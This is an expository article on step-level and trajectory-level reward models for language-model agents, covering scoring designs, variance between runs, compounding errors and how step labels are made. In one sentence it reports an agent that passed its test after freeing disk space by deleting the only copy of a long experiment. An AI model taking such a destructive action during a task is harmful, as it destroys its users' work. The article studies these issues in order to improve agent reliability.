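# Step-level and trajectory-level reward models as feedback for language-model agents

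## Agents, trajectories and the rewards they receive

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by acting on something outside itself, such as a website, a terminal or a game. It writes a command, reads the result and writes the next one, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. A reward model is a separate model trained to score the text of this work. Step-level reward models score each step the agent takes, while trajectory-level reward models give a single score to a whole attempt. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate steps or attempts, to send criticism back to the agent while it works, and to train it.

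Language-model agents need reward models because their performance is inconsistent. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and if a run has fifty steps, a pass or fail at the end doesn't show which of them made the difference.

### The loop and the history

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) introduced the pattern that many agents still follow. In each step, the model writes a thought in ordinary language and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. Thoughts don't affect the environment, but they enter the context, which is the text the model reads before writing more. The model can use them to plan, keep track of progress or note that something has gone wrong. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct agents beat earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household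 chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Write u for the instruction, o₀ for what the agent sees first, and zₜ, aₜ and oₜ for the thought, action and observation of step t. The history before step t is then

hₜ = (u, o₀, z₁, a₁, o₁, …, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

The policy, π, is the model seen as a probability distribution from which thoughts and actions come. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split it into two parts:

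π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π(zₜ | hₜ) · π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

The agent samples a thought given the history, then an action given the history and that thought. The environment returns an observation, oₜ, all three are added to the history, and the loop repeats. The trajectory, τ, is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last action. It includes both the text the agent wrote and the observation tokens it received.

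*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older way of training language models as a one-step decision problem, in which the episode ends once the model responds to a prompt. An agent instead makes many decisions and sees only part of the world it is changing. Typical runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), and one software-repair set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent misreads a price at turn 3, the mistake is still in the text at turn 60.

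Suppose an agent on a shopping site is told to buy a blue mug for under $10, and makes three runs. In run A, it opens the product page, checks the colour and the $9 price, and buys the right mug. In run B, it carelessly orders the first search result without opening the page, and gets the right mug by luck. In run C, it makes the same careful checks as in run A, but the page is unluckily out of date. The price has risen to $12, so the mug it buys is over the limit.

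Both kinds of luck occur in practice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal tasks and bioinformatics. In one run that passed its final test, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment, a mistake like the one in run B but with far worse consequences. The paper labels a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so under this rule the agent in run C would also have made no mistake.

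### Why the same task goes differently each time

Both the policy and the environment introduce chance. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one, so runs A and B can be identical until the draw that decides between opening the page and ordering at once. In the environment, prices change, pages load late and search results come back in a new order. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes agents as working under "unknown, stochastic transitions", which means that nobody can list in advance what an action will lead to. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Its derivation of step scores depends on that assumption, which suits a text game better than a live shop.

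Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs. They tested three models under two scaffolds (the programs that run the loop), ten times per setting, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and collected 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst scores from ten identical passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

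Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples, to zero did not remove the spread. In principle the model then always picks its most likely word, but rounding and batching on the servers still vary, as do the environments. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, setting the temperature to zero also lowered average success under one scaffold, from 31.4% with normal sampling to 20.4%.

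Under the other scaffold, again with normal sampling, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and only 15.5% all five times. At run time, a reward model that selects one of the five attempts could raise the success rate from 34.4% to at most 52.9% without any change to the agent. It would reach that limit if it selected a successful attempt whenever there was one.

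### How errors compound

If a task requires all N of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability pᴺ, so longer tasks are more likely to fail. At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time. Even at 99% per step, a 69-step run succeeds slightly less than half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so 70% becomes 49%. The evidence so far for a constant risk is only suggestive.

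Real runs depart from the formula partly because agents can recover from mistakes. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake still solved the task. The share was 72% in software repair, where a failing test exposes the error, and 19% in terminal work, where feedback is poorer.

Errors also cluster. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software rates were fixed, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, close to the 5% in the textbook calculation. But about 53% of twenty-step stretches would be free of error, compared with 37% if errors were independent at the same overall rate, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer stretches. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes independent compounding as "a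 useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and suggests that outcomes tend to split between runs that go well and runs that derail completely.

One likely cause of the clustering is that the agent keeps rereading earlier mistakes in its context, which makes later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In a manual reading of failed runs, roughly 48% of those on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are estimates, and people can often disagree about whether a given step was correct on such tasks.

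If errors start early and leave traces, a second reader might catch them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found some support for this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages deserve some caution. Searching for the bad step also has limits, because in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, problems built up gradually without a single decisive mistake.

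### Four kinds of reward

An outcome check tests the final result with a program or a reference answer, without using a learned model. For the mug, it could be a script that opens the order record and checks whether the colour is blue and the price is below ten dollars. Runs A and B pass, and run C fails.

An outcome reward model is a learned model that predicts from the text of a run whether the finished attempt reached the right result. It learns from past attempts whose results a person or program checked, and it is useful when no check is available at the moment of choice. Because it predicts the result, it can be wrong in ways that a script reading the order record cannot. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction for single steps, between a learned scorer and a programmed test whose result is "checked rather than predicted".

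A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model or PRM, is a learned model that scores each step. In run B, it would score the act of ordering from the search results separately from whatever followed. Depending on the model, the score may be the probability that the step is correct or the expected final reward if the agent takes this action and then continues with its current policy.

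A trajectory-level reward model is a learned model that takes a whole trajectory as input and outputs a single evaluation, which may reflect how the agent did the work as well as the result. If it was trained to rate careful work more highly, it could rank run A above run B even though both ended with the same mug.

### From mathematics to agents

Learned step-level and trajectory-level reward models grew out of work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. They labelled solutions by the final answer alone and acknowledged that flawed reasoning with a right answer would count as correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based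 feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared such outcome-supervised models with process-supervised ones, for which people had marked the first major mistake in each solution. The two performed nearly equally on final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for labelling steps on a harder set of problems. Their reward model, trained on 800,000 human step labels from 75,000 solutions, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems.

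In 2025 Choudhury and, separately, Xi and colleagues applied step-level reward models to agents, each publishing a method called AgentPRM. They had to adapt the approach because, unlike a line of algebra, an agent's action often can't be judged right or wrong without regard to what comes after it. A click on the wrong link does little harm if the back button works, as Xi and colleagues observe, and a detour to the login page looks like a step away from the goal even when the agent must log in to post a comment. Both methods therefore score a step by its effect on the chance of eventual success. The field has since shifted towards agents. Among the methods for dividing credit within a run that Zhang counted up to July 2026, 31 dealt with agents, alone or together with reasoning, and 21 dealt with reasoning only.

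The mathematics papers also show why "trajectory-level" and "outcome" mean different things. "Trajectory-level" describes how much of a run gets one score, while "outcome" describes what the score measures. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was an outcome model, but by default it made a prediction after every token, and the outcome-supervised model of Uesato and colleagues made one after every step.

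| | A score for each token or step | One score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| About the result | Outcome-supervised model of Uesato and colleagues | Outcome reward model of Xi and colleagues |
| About the work | Process reward model of Lightman and colleagues | A judge that marks run B down for not checking the price |

Names in the literature do not follow this grid. Choudhury defines a process reward model as the expected final reward after a given action. The outcome-supervised model of Uesato and colleagues estimated almost exactly the same thing after each step, but has the opposite name. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast outcome models, which "judge only final answers", with process models that work "at the step or trajectory level", so they count every trajectory-level score as process. It is safer to check how much of the run a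 model scores at once and what its labels describe than to rely on its name.

### Three meanings of "stabilising"

Papers and product descriptions often credit reward models with making agents more stable. The word covers three effects that need separate evidence.

It can mean more reliable results from a fixed agent, whose weights don't change while a reward model selects or criticises its work. Even then, a higher average success rate doesn't necessarily mean greater consistency. Two agents can both average 50%, but one that always solves the same half of its tasks will solve 50% of them five times in a row, while one with an even chance on every task will solve only 3% five times in a row. Telling them apart takes repeated runs, and a gain of two or three percentage points from a single run is within the spread Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

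Stability can also mean less noisy training. Choudhury uses "stabilize" in this sense to describe a method of shaping step rewards when training samples are few. Zhang points out that with a single reward at the end of a run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it, so the training signal doesn't separate the mistake from the correct actions. Evidence of stable training is a success rate that rises without collapsing and follows much the same curve when the training is repeated. An agent that learned smoothly may still behave erratically in use, because its policy is still a probability distribution over actions and its environment is still unpredictable.

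Finally, it can mean fewer invalid steps within a run, such as malformed commands, clicks on buttons that do not exist, or the same action repeated many times. These are easy to count and tempting to report. Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, but only 35% of those actions were new errors. The rest resulted from earlier mistakes, often in the agent's reasoning. A reward model that blocks bad commands may therefore reduce invalid steps without raising the success rate, if the agent's plan was bound to fail from the start.

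## How a reward model turns a trajectory's tokens into a score

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. It uses the last token's hidden state to assign a probability to each possible next token. Developers commonly get a score from this process in one of four ways, which differ in which tokens they read, which they score, and how much luck can affect the result.

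### A scalar head

The most direct design replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. If e is the hidden state at the last token of the input, then

score = w · e + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained a model of this kind for agents. (It is not one of the two methods called AgentPRM.) To score step t, the model reads the instruction, all earlier steps, and the newest thought and action. The label V estimates how well the agent will do from that point on, and training minimises the mean squared error over N examples:

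(1/N) Σ (score − V)².

If the same input appears with different labels, the score that minimizes squared error is the average of those labels. Suppose ten runs look identical up to some step, and eight of them go on to succeed. If success is labeled 1 and failure 0, the best score at that step is 0.8. The model can therefore learn a probability of success from labels that are only 0 or 1.

Other training objectives give the number a different meaning. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describes the Bradley–Terry loss, which developers use when they only know that one attempt, τ⁺, is better than another, τ⁻:

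−log σ(score(τ⁺) − score(τ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both has no effect. A model trained this way can rank two attempts at buying a mug, but its scores are not probabilities of success.

### The probability of a label token

The second design keeps the layer that predicts the next token and asks the model a question. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, give their model the full log of a software-repair run and the final patch, which is the agent's change to the code. The prompt then asks whether the assistant resolved the user's request, and training teaches the model to answer YES or NO. If ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the log-probabilities of those two tokens,

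score = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60, NO 0.15, and all other tokens 0.25 together, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

This method is similar to a scalar head, because the formula equals σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), and a language model normally computes that difference as a weighted sum of the numbers in e. The main practical difference is that the weights start from what the model has already learned about the words "yes" and "no", while a new scalar head is trained from scratch.

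*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses the same design to score single steps in mathematics and code. The model takes as input the question, all earlier steps and the step under evaluation, then predicts "+" or "-". In the training data, a step is labeled "+" if at least one of five continuations from it reached a correct answer. The score therefore estimates the probability that at least one of five continuations succeeds. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, that probability is 67%, so a perfectly trained model would output 0.67 for the step, not 0.20.

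### A written judgement

A generative reward model writes text before giving its score. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, built one called Agent-RRM. It reads a whole trajectory and writes an analysis, a critique that points out specific flaws, and a score s between 0 and 1. If c stands for the analysis and critique together,

p(c, s | τ) = p(c | τ) · p(s | τ, c).

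A reward model that writes a critique before its score can give the same run different scores, because the score depends on which critique it samples. Averaging several judgements reduces this noise but takes more compute. Fan and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 28,000 judgements written by a larger language model, then used reinforcement learning on another 90,000 examples that the larger model had also annotated, so the trained model's scores reflect the larger model's judgements.

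Developers can send a generative model's critique to the agent, which they can't do with a bare number. But generative models are slower because they have to write their judgement token by token. The model of Shum and colleagues outputs a single token, so it can process its entire input in parallel. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that generative models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model in some reasoning settings, especially for choosing among finished answers.

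Some models combine the designs by writing out their reasoning and then taking the probability of "Yes" as the score. Others give no score. Xia and colleagues also tried an untrained language model as a judge, which read five attempts together and returned the number of the best one. They did not score the attempts separately because several might tie.

### The implicit reward

The fourth design compares how likely two language models are to write what the agent wrote. Let yₜ be the thought and action of step t together, and hₜ the history before them. The implicit reward for the step is

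rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | hₜ)],

where π_φ is the trained model, π_ref is a reference model, often the same model before training, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Suppose the reference model, looking at the search results for the mug, opens the product page half the time and orders the first result the other half. After training, the model opens the page 82% of the time and orders at once 18% of the time. With β = 0.2, opening the page earns 0.2 × log(0.82/0.50) = +0.10, and ordering at once earns 0.2 × log(0.18/0.50) = −0.20.

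Dividing by the reference probability corrects for how unusual the text is. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer-service example in which the trained model's log-probabilities alone gave correct tool calls low scores, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The reference model also assigned them low probability, so the ratio gave them positive scores.

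To see why the step rewards add up to a score for the outcome, start with the probability of a whole trajectory. It is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the model writes yₜ and the probability that the environment answers with oₜ:

P(τ) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | hₜ) · P_env(oₜ | hₜ, yₜ).

Now divide this probability under π_φ by the probability under π_ref. The environment behaves the same way whichever model is acting, so its terms cancel:

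P_φ(τ) / P_ref(τ) = ∏ₜ π_φ(yₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | hₜ).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and multiplying by β gives

R_φ(τ) = β log [P_φ(τ) / P_ref(τ)] = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

This holds for any two language models, so R_φ(τ) is linked to success only through training. Developers treat R_φ(τ) as a prediction of the outcome and adjust π_φ to make the prediction accurate. Xia and colleagues did this with squared error against the environment's final reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of better and worse trajectories, with a recent copy of the agent as the reference. Neither method requires labels for individual steps.

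The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also gives a meaning to the running total qₜ = r₁ + … + rₜ. The total is a kind of average of the final score over everything that could happen next if the reference model took over:

qₜ = β log E_ref[exp(R_φ(τ)/β) | the first t steps].

This follows from splitting the probability ratio for the full run into a factor for the first t steps and a factor for the rest. Averaging the second factor over continuations from π_ref cancels its denominator and leaves the sum of the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible continuations. That sum is 1, so only the first factor remains. Because of the exponential, good continuations count for more in qₜ than in an ordinary average.

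A reward model can get a trajectory's total score right and still get the scores of individual steps wrong. If a two-step run should total 1, step scores of +0.9 and +0.1 fit as well as +0.1 and +0.9. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* criticizes credit for single steps as "weakly identified" for this reason. A perfect fit on every possible trajectory would remove the problem, because the probabilities of whole trajectories determine the probabilities of their steps. But Xia and colleagues trained on only 16 trajectories per task.

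Developers also have to decide how to combine token scores into a step score. The derivation requires a sum, but a long thought can then gain or lose more than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but the step scores no longer add up exactly to R_φ(τ). Oh and colleagues found that the best rule depended on the use. Averaging the token scores within each step and then taking the lowest step score worked well for choosing among attempts. For predicting success, it worked better to take the highest token score in each step and average these across steps.

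| Design | Example | What it reads | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | Xia and colleagues | Instruction and history, up to the newest action | The position reached after that action, as one number |
| Label token | Shum and colleagues | The whole log and the final patch | The whole run, through one answer token |
| Written judgement | Fan and colleagues | The whole trajectory | The whole run, as a number at the end of a text |
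| Implicit reward | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Instruction and history, including observations | The thought and action tokens of each step |

An implicit reward model takes observation tokens as input but should not score them. The environment's terms cancel in the derivation because its real probabilities are the same in both trajectories. Two language models would usually assign different probabilities to observation tokens, so including those tokens in the sum would credit the agent for text it didn't write.

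### Scoring before or after the observation

Whether a model reads the newest observation also changes what its score means. Write V(hₜ) for the expected final reward from history hₜ if the agent continues with its current policy, and Q(hₜ, yₜ) for the expected final reward once it has chosen yₜ but before the environment has answered. When the observation arrives, the history becomes hₜ₊₁ and the expected reward becomes V(hₜ₊₁). Before then, all that can be known is the average over possible observations:

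Q(hₜ, yₜ) = E[V(hₜ₊₁) | hₜ, yₜ].

The advantage of an action, Q(hₜ, yₜ) − V(hₜ), is how much the action raises or lowers the expected reward compared with what the agent usually does.

In the earlier mug example, the reward is 1 for the right mug and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first search result is listed as a blue mug for $9 half the time, and 20% of such listings are out of date. Ordering it without looking then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the agent opens the page and sees the right mug, it orders it and succeeds 80% of the time. If it sees the wrong mug, it goes back, keeps looking, and succeeds 60% of the time. The expected reward for opening the page is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. If the agent orders without looking half the time and opens the page the other half, its expected reward at the search results is 0.55.

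| Run and action | V before the action | Q, before the observation | V after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens the page, sees blue and $9 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A: buys, and the price is $9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B: orders the first result, which is right | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C: opens the page, sees blue and $9 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C: buys, but the price is now $12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

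A reward model that scores the action before reading the result gives run B's careless order 0.40 and run C's careful purchase 0.80. If it also reads the order confirmation, the scores become 1.00 and 0.00. Both pairs of scores are correct estimates, but only the first pair measures the quality of the decision.

The default version of AgentRM estimates Q, even though its labels are the values of states that include the newest observation. That observation is not in the model's input, so training with squared error moves its score towards the average value over the possible observations, which is Q. The verifiers in *E-valuator* (2025) give a score after each observation arrives, so one trained to predict success would estimate V(hₜ₊₁).

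The difference matters when an agent uses scores to choose its next action. If it can copy or reset its environment, as in many text games, it can try several actions and score the results. It can't do this with purchases, sent emails or deleted files, so it needs to score those actions before taking them.

It also matters for implicit rewards. In the derivation, the step rewards always add up to R_φ(τ), but R_φ(τ) cannot always match the real outcome. Runs A and C contain the same thoughts and actions and the same observations up to the purchase, so any pair of models gives them the same total, although one succeeds and the other fails. Oh and colleagues analysed agents trained to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training has found the best possible policy, then β times the log-ratio equals the advantage exactly, even in a random environment. The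 final reward R is then

R = V(h₁) + Σ rₜ + Σ [V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, yₜ)].

The last sum measures how much better or worse the observations were than expected. In a predictable environment this sum is zero, so the implicit rewards add up to the outcome minus V(h₁). V(h₁) is the same for every attempt from the same starting point.

The earlier figure of 82% comes from the best policy for this shop with β = 0.2. Including the penalty raises the starting value from 0.55 to 0.60. Run A's total is 0.60 + 0.10 for opening the page + 0.30 from good luck = 1. Run B's is 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.60 = 1, and run C's is 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.70 = 0. The implicit rewards rank A and C equally, at 0.10, and B below them, at −0.20. This order is right for judging decisions but wrong for finding the attempts that succeeded.

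A small experiment by Oh and colleagues fits this account. They trained an agent on two puzzle games, made 128 attempts at each of 64 test puzzles per game, and used the log-ratio to pick one attempt per puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the log-ratio with the true reference model picked a successful attempt every time. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but fell well short of perfect selection. For most public models, nobody outside the developer can check how close training came to the best policy, so it is an assumption that their log-ratio equals the advantage.

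### Which tokens carry the signal

Xia and colleagues tested which parts of the input AgentRM needs by training versions of the scalar-head model on different inputs and having each one choose among five finished attempts at every task. The table gives the results on nine benchmarks, with the number of test tasks in brackets. The second column gives the agent's score without a reward model, from a single attempt in which it always takes the most likely next token.

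| Benchmark | No reward model | Thoughts, actions, earlier observations | Last observation added | No observations | No thoughts | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (200) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Sciworld (90) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 52.2 | 43.4 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| BabyAI (112) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
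| Jericho (20) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 32.1 | 22.1 |
| PDDL (60) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 25.4 |
| Maze (25) | 52.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 44.0 |
| ToolQuery (60) | 76.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| ToolOperation (40) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
| Weighted average | 52.7 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

Xia and colleagues conclude from the averages that the model relies mainly on action tokens. The results give this some support. With actions alone, the average gain over the agent without a reward model is 5.6 points, about 64% of the gain with the full input.

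The average hides large differences, though. Without observations, Sciworld, a set of simulated science experiments, falls from 50.1 to 43.4, and the text games in Jericho fall from 30.0 to 23.4, while Maze rises from 80 to 88. The losses barely affect the average because it weights benchmarks by size, and WebShop and ALFWorld make up 45% of the test tasks while Jericho makes up less than 3%. If every benchmark counted equally, going from the full input to actions alone would lower the average by 7.0 points instead of 3.2, and Maze would account for 4 of the 7. Some of the changes are also unreliable because the test sets are small. Maze has only 25 mazes, so its rise without observations is a difference of two mazes, while its fall to 44 with actions alone is a difference of nine.

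The action-only model keeps nearly all of the gain or exceeds it on WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI and ToolQuery, but does worse than using no reward model on Sciworld, Jericho, PDDL, Maze and ToolOperation. The latter five include the three benchmarks with the longest runs, which average 15 to 20 turns. The model may succeed on the first four because commands can reveal what the agent saw. For example, an ALFWorld command to take an object from a particular place suggests that the object was there.

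The experiment also has no version without actions, so it can't show that actions matter more than everything else. It does show that thoughts and observations can often replace each other. In Maze, removing either one does no harm, but removing both cuts the score almost in half. In Jericho, however, the thoughts don't make up for the loss of the observations.

Adding the last observation raised the average by only 0.5 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to infer what an action will lead to. That ability may depend on the underlying model's training. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that training terminal agents only on the actions in example runs made them worse at predicting the terminal's responses than before training, while training on both actions and observations made them better. A reward model built from an agent trained only on actions may therefore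 be worse at inferring consequences. A simpler explanation for the small gain is that the last observation is only one of many in a finished run.

The results differ for software repair. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained label-token models to choose among 26 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for an agent that solved 34.4% of them on a single try. When the models read the full trajectory and the final patch, the attempts they selected solved 42.8% of the tasks. This fell to 41.4% when the agent's thoughts were removed and to 37.6% when the models read only the patch. Although the tests check only the patch, reading it alone gave less than half of the gain over a single try.

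The paper argues that the model relies on the agent's thoughts and that they can mislead it. The model predicted that one failed run would pass, and it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked. This is a real danger, but removing the thoughts lowered performance by only 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Most of the loss in the patch-only version must therefore come from removing the rest of the record, such as the commands the agent ran and their output.

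*When to Trust Imagination* (2026) tested the effect of removing actions from a verifier's input, though for a robot rather than a language-model agent. The verifier decides whether the robot should continue a planned series of movements. When the verifier had all its inputs, the robot succeeded 76.4% of the time on five hard tasks. Success fell to 71.6% without the predicted images of what would happen next, 72.4% without the current camera image, 73.4% without the planned actions, and 74.8% without the instruction tokens. Removing either the predicted images or the current image lowered success more than removing the planned actions, though the differences are small.

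Retraining a model without part of its input shows whether other information can replace that part, but not which tokens the original model used. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) measures this more directly. It defines a token's influence as the change in the score if an uninformative token replaced it, and estimates this for every token in one forward and one backward pass. Adding up the influence of AgentRM's thought, action and observation tokens separately would test the claim about actions without retraining. The method requires a score that changes smoothly with the input, so it suits scalar heads and label tokens better than scores written as text.

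### Long runs, missing text and screenshots

A reward model can only use what fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once, and agent runs are often too long to fit. Shum and colleagues measured the effect on software repair by varying the window and using the reward model to select among 32 attempts at each task. Any attempt that didn't fit got no score, so it could not be selected.

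| Context window (tokens) | Attempts it could score | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The agent solved 67.0% of tasks on a single try, so the smallest window gave no benefit. Several earlier reward models for software agents had windows of 32,000 tokens, which would have excluded seven out of eight of these attempts. Leaving out long attempts also biases the choice, since hard tasks tend to need more steps. A larger window takes more memory, but according to Shum and colleagues, 256,000 tokens need only about twice as much as 32,000.

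The alternative is to cut the text, which can remove evidence that matters. Cutting also hurts judges that compare several attempts in one prompt, because each extra attempt takes up space. Xia and colleagues give this as one reason their untrained judge gained little from more attempts.

The programs that run agents often shorten long tool responses, so text may be missing before the reward model reads the trajectory. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) looked at 500 software-repair runs from the CoderForge collection. In 203 of them, the agent opened a file and received only part of it. In 115 of those, at least one of the partly received files was one that the reference solution changes. If the line with the bug was in the missing part, even a reward model with an unlimited context window couldn't see it in that response.

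For agents that work through a screen, observations are images. A model that handles both text and images turns each screenshot into tokens and processes them alongside the text, so all four designs can work in the same way. An implicit reward model, for example, takes the screenshots as input but scores only the text the agent wrote. A long run may contain more screenshots than fit in the window, so the difficulty is again deciding what to keep.

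*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the final screen usually holds critical evidence of whether the agent completed the task, which makes it the last one to discard. But it may not be enough. If the agent buying a mug ends on a page that confirms the order but doesn't show the colour, no reward model can read the colour from that image. The paper proposes making the reward model an agent too, so that it can open the order page and check the colour.

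## Where the labels for step scores come from

An implicit reward model can learn from the results of whole runs, but most other step-level models need training examples in which individual steps already have scores, called labels. A script can label a finished purchase by reading the order record, but it usually can't determine how good the agent's third click was. To score that click, developers instead ask people, finish the run many times from that point, estimate from the reward model's own predictions, or compare the agent with an expert.

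### Human grading

For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a mathematical solution as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels at least 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

Other datasets record only where a solution first goes wrong. For a solution with T steps, the label is the number of the first wrong step, or T + 1 if there is no error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows this convention because it is unclear what "correct" means after the first error, when a later step may be a correct calculation with a wrong number. The convention suits agents less well, since an agent that clicks the wrong link can go back and take only correct steps afterwards. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people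 therefore labelled how effective each step of a tool-using agent was.

Human labels are expensive and cover only the text that people graded. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, and another on labels they had generated automatically. The automatic labels gave better results on MATH, a set of competition problems, but this doesn't show that they were more accurate. The automatic dataset was four times larger, and the solutions graded in PRM800K were by GPT-4, while the test used solutions by a LLaMA model.

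### Rollouts from each step

To label a step automatically, Wang, Li and colleagues cut the solution off after that step, have a model called the completer finish it N times, and check each final answer. If K of the N rollouts succeed, there are two common ways to set the label:

- average: K/N
- any success: 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

Suppose the shopping agent has just opened a category page, and from there it would buy the right mug half the time. The developer estimates this rate by running 16 rollouts from that page, and nine succeed. The average label is 9/16 = 0.56. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/16) = 0.125, so the number of successes typically differs from the expected eight by about two. Halving the standard error would take 64 rollouts. The any-success label is 1. It would be 0 only if all 16 rollouts failed, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening.

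The table gives the chance that the any-success label is 1.

| True success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.998% |

More rollouts make the average more accurate but make the any-success label worse at separating fair steps from good ones. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared automatic labels with their own grading of 160 steps. The any-success labels were right 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more, which they attributed to false positives. The averages moved closer to the human labels with more rollouts. Reward models trained on either kind of label still performed about equally well. The main dataset used the any-success rule with eight rollouts, because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as one of two tokens.

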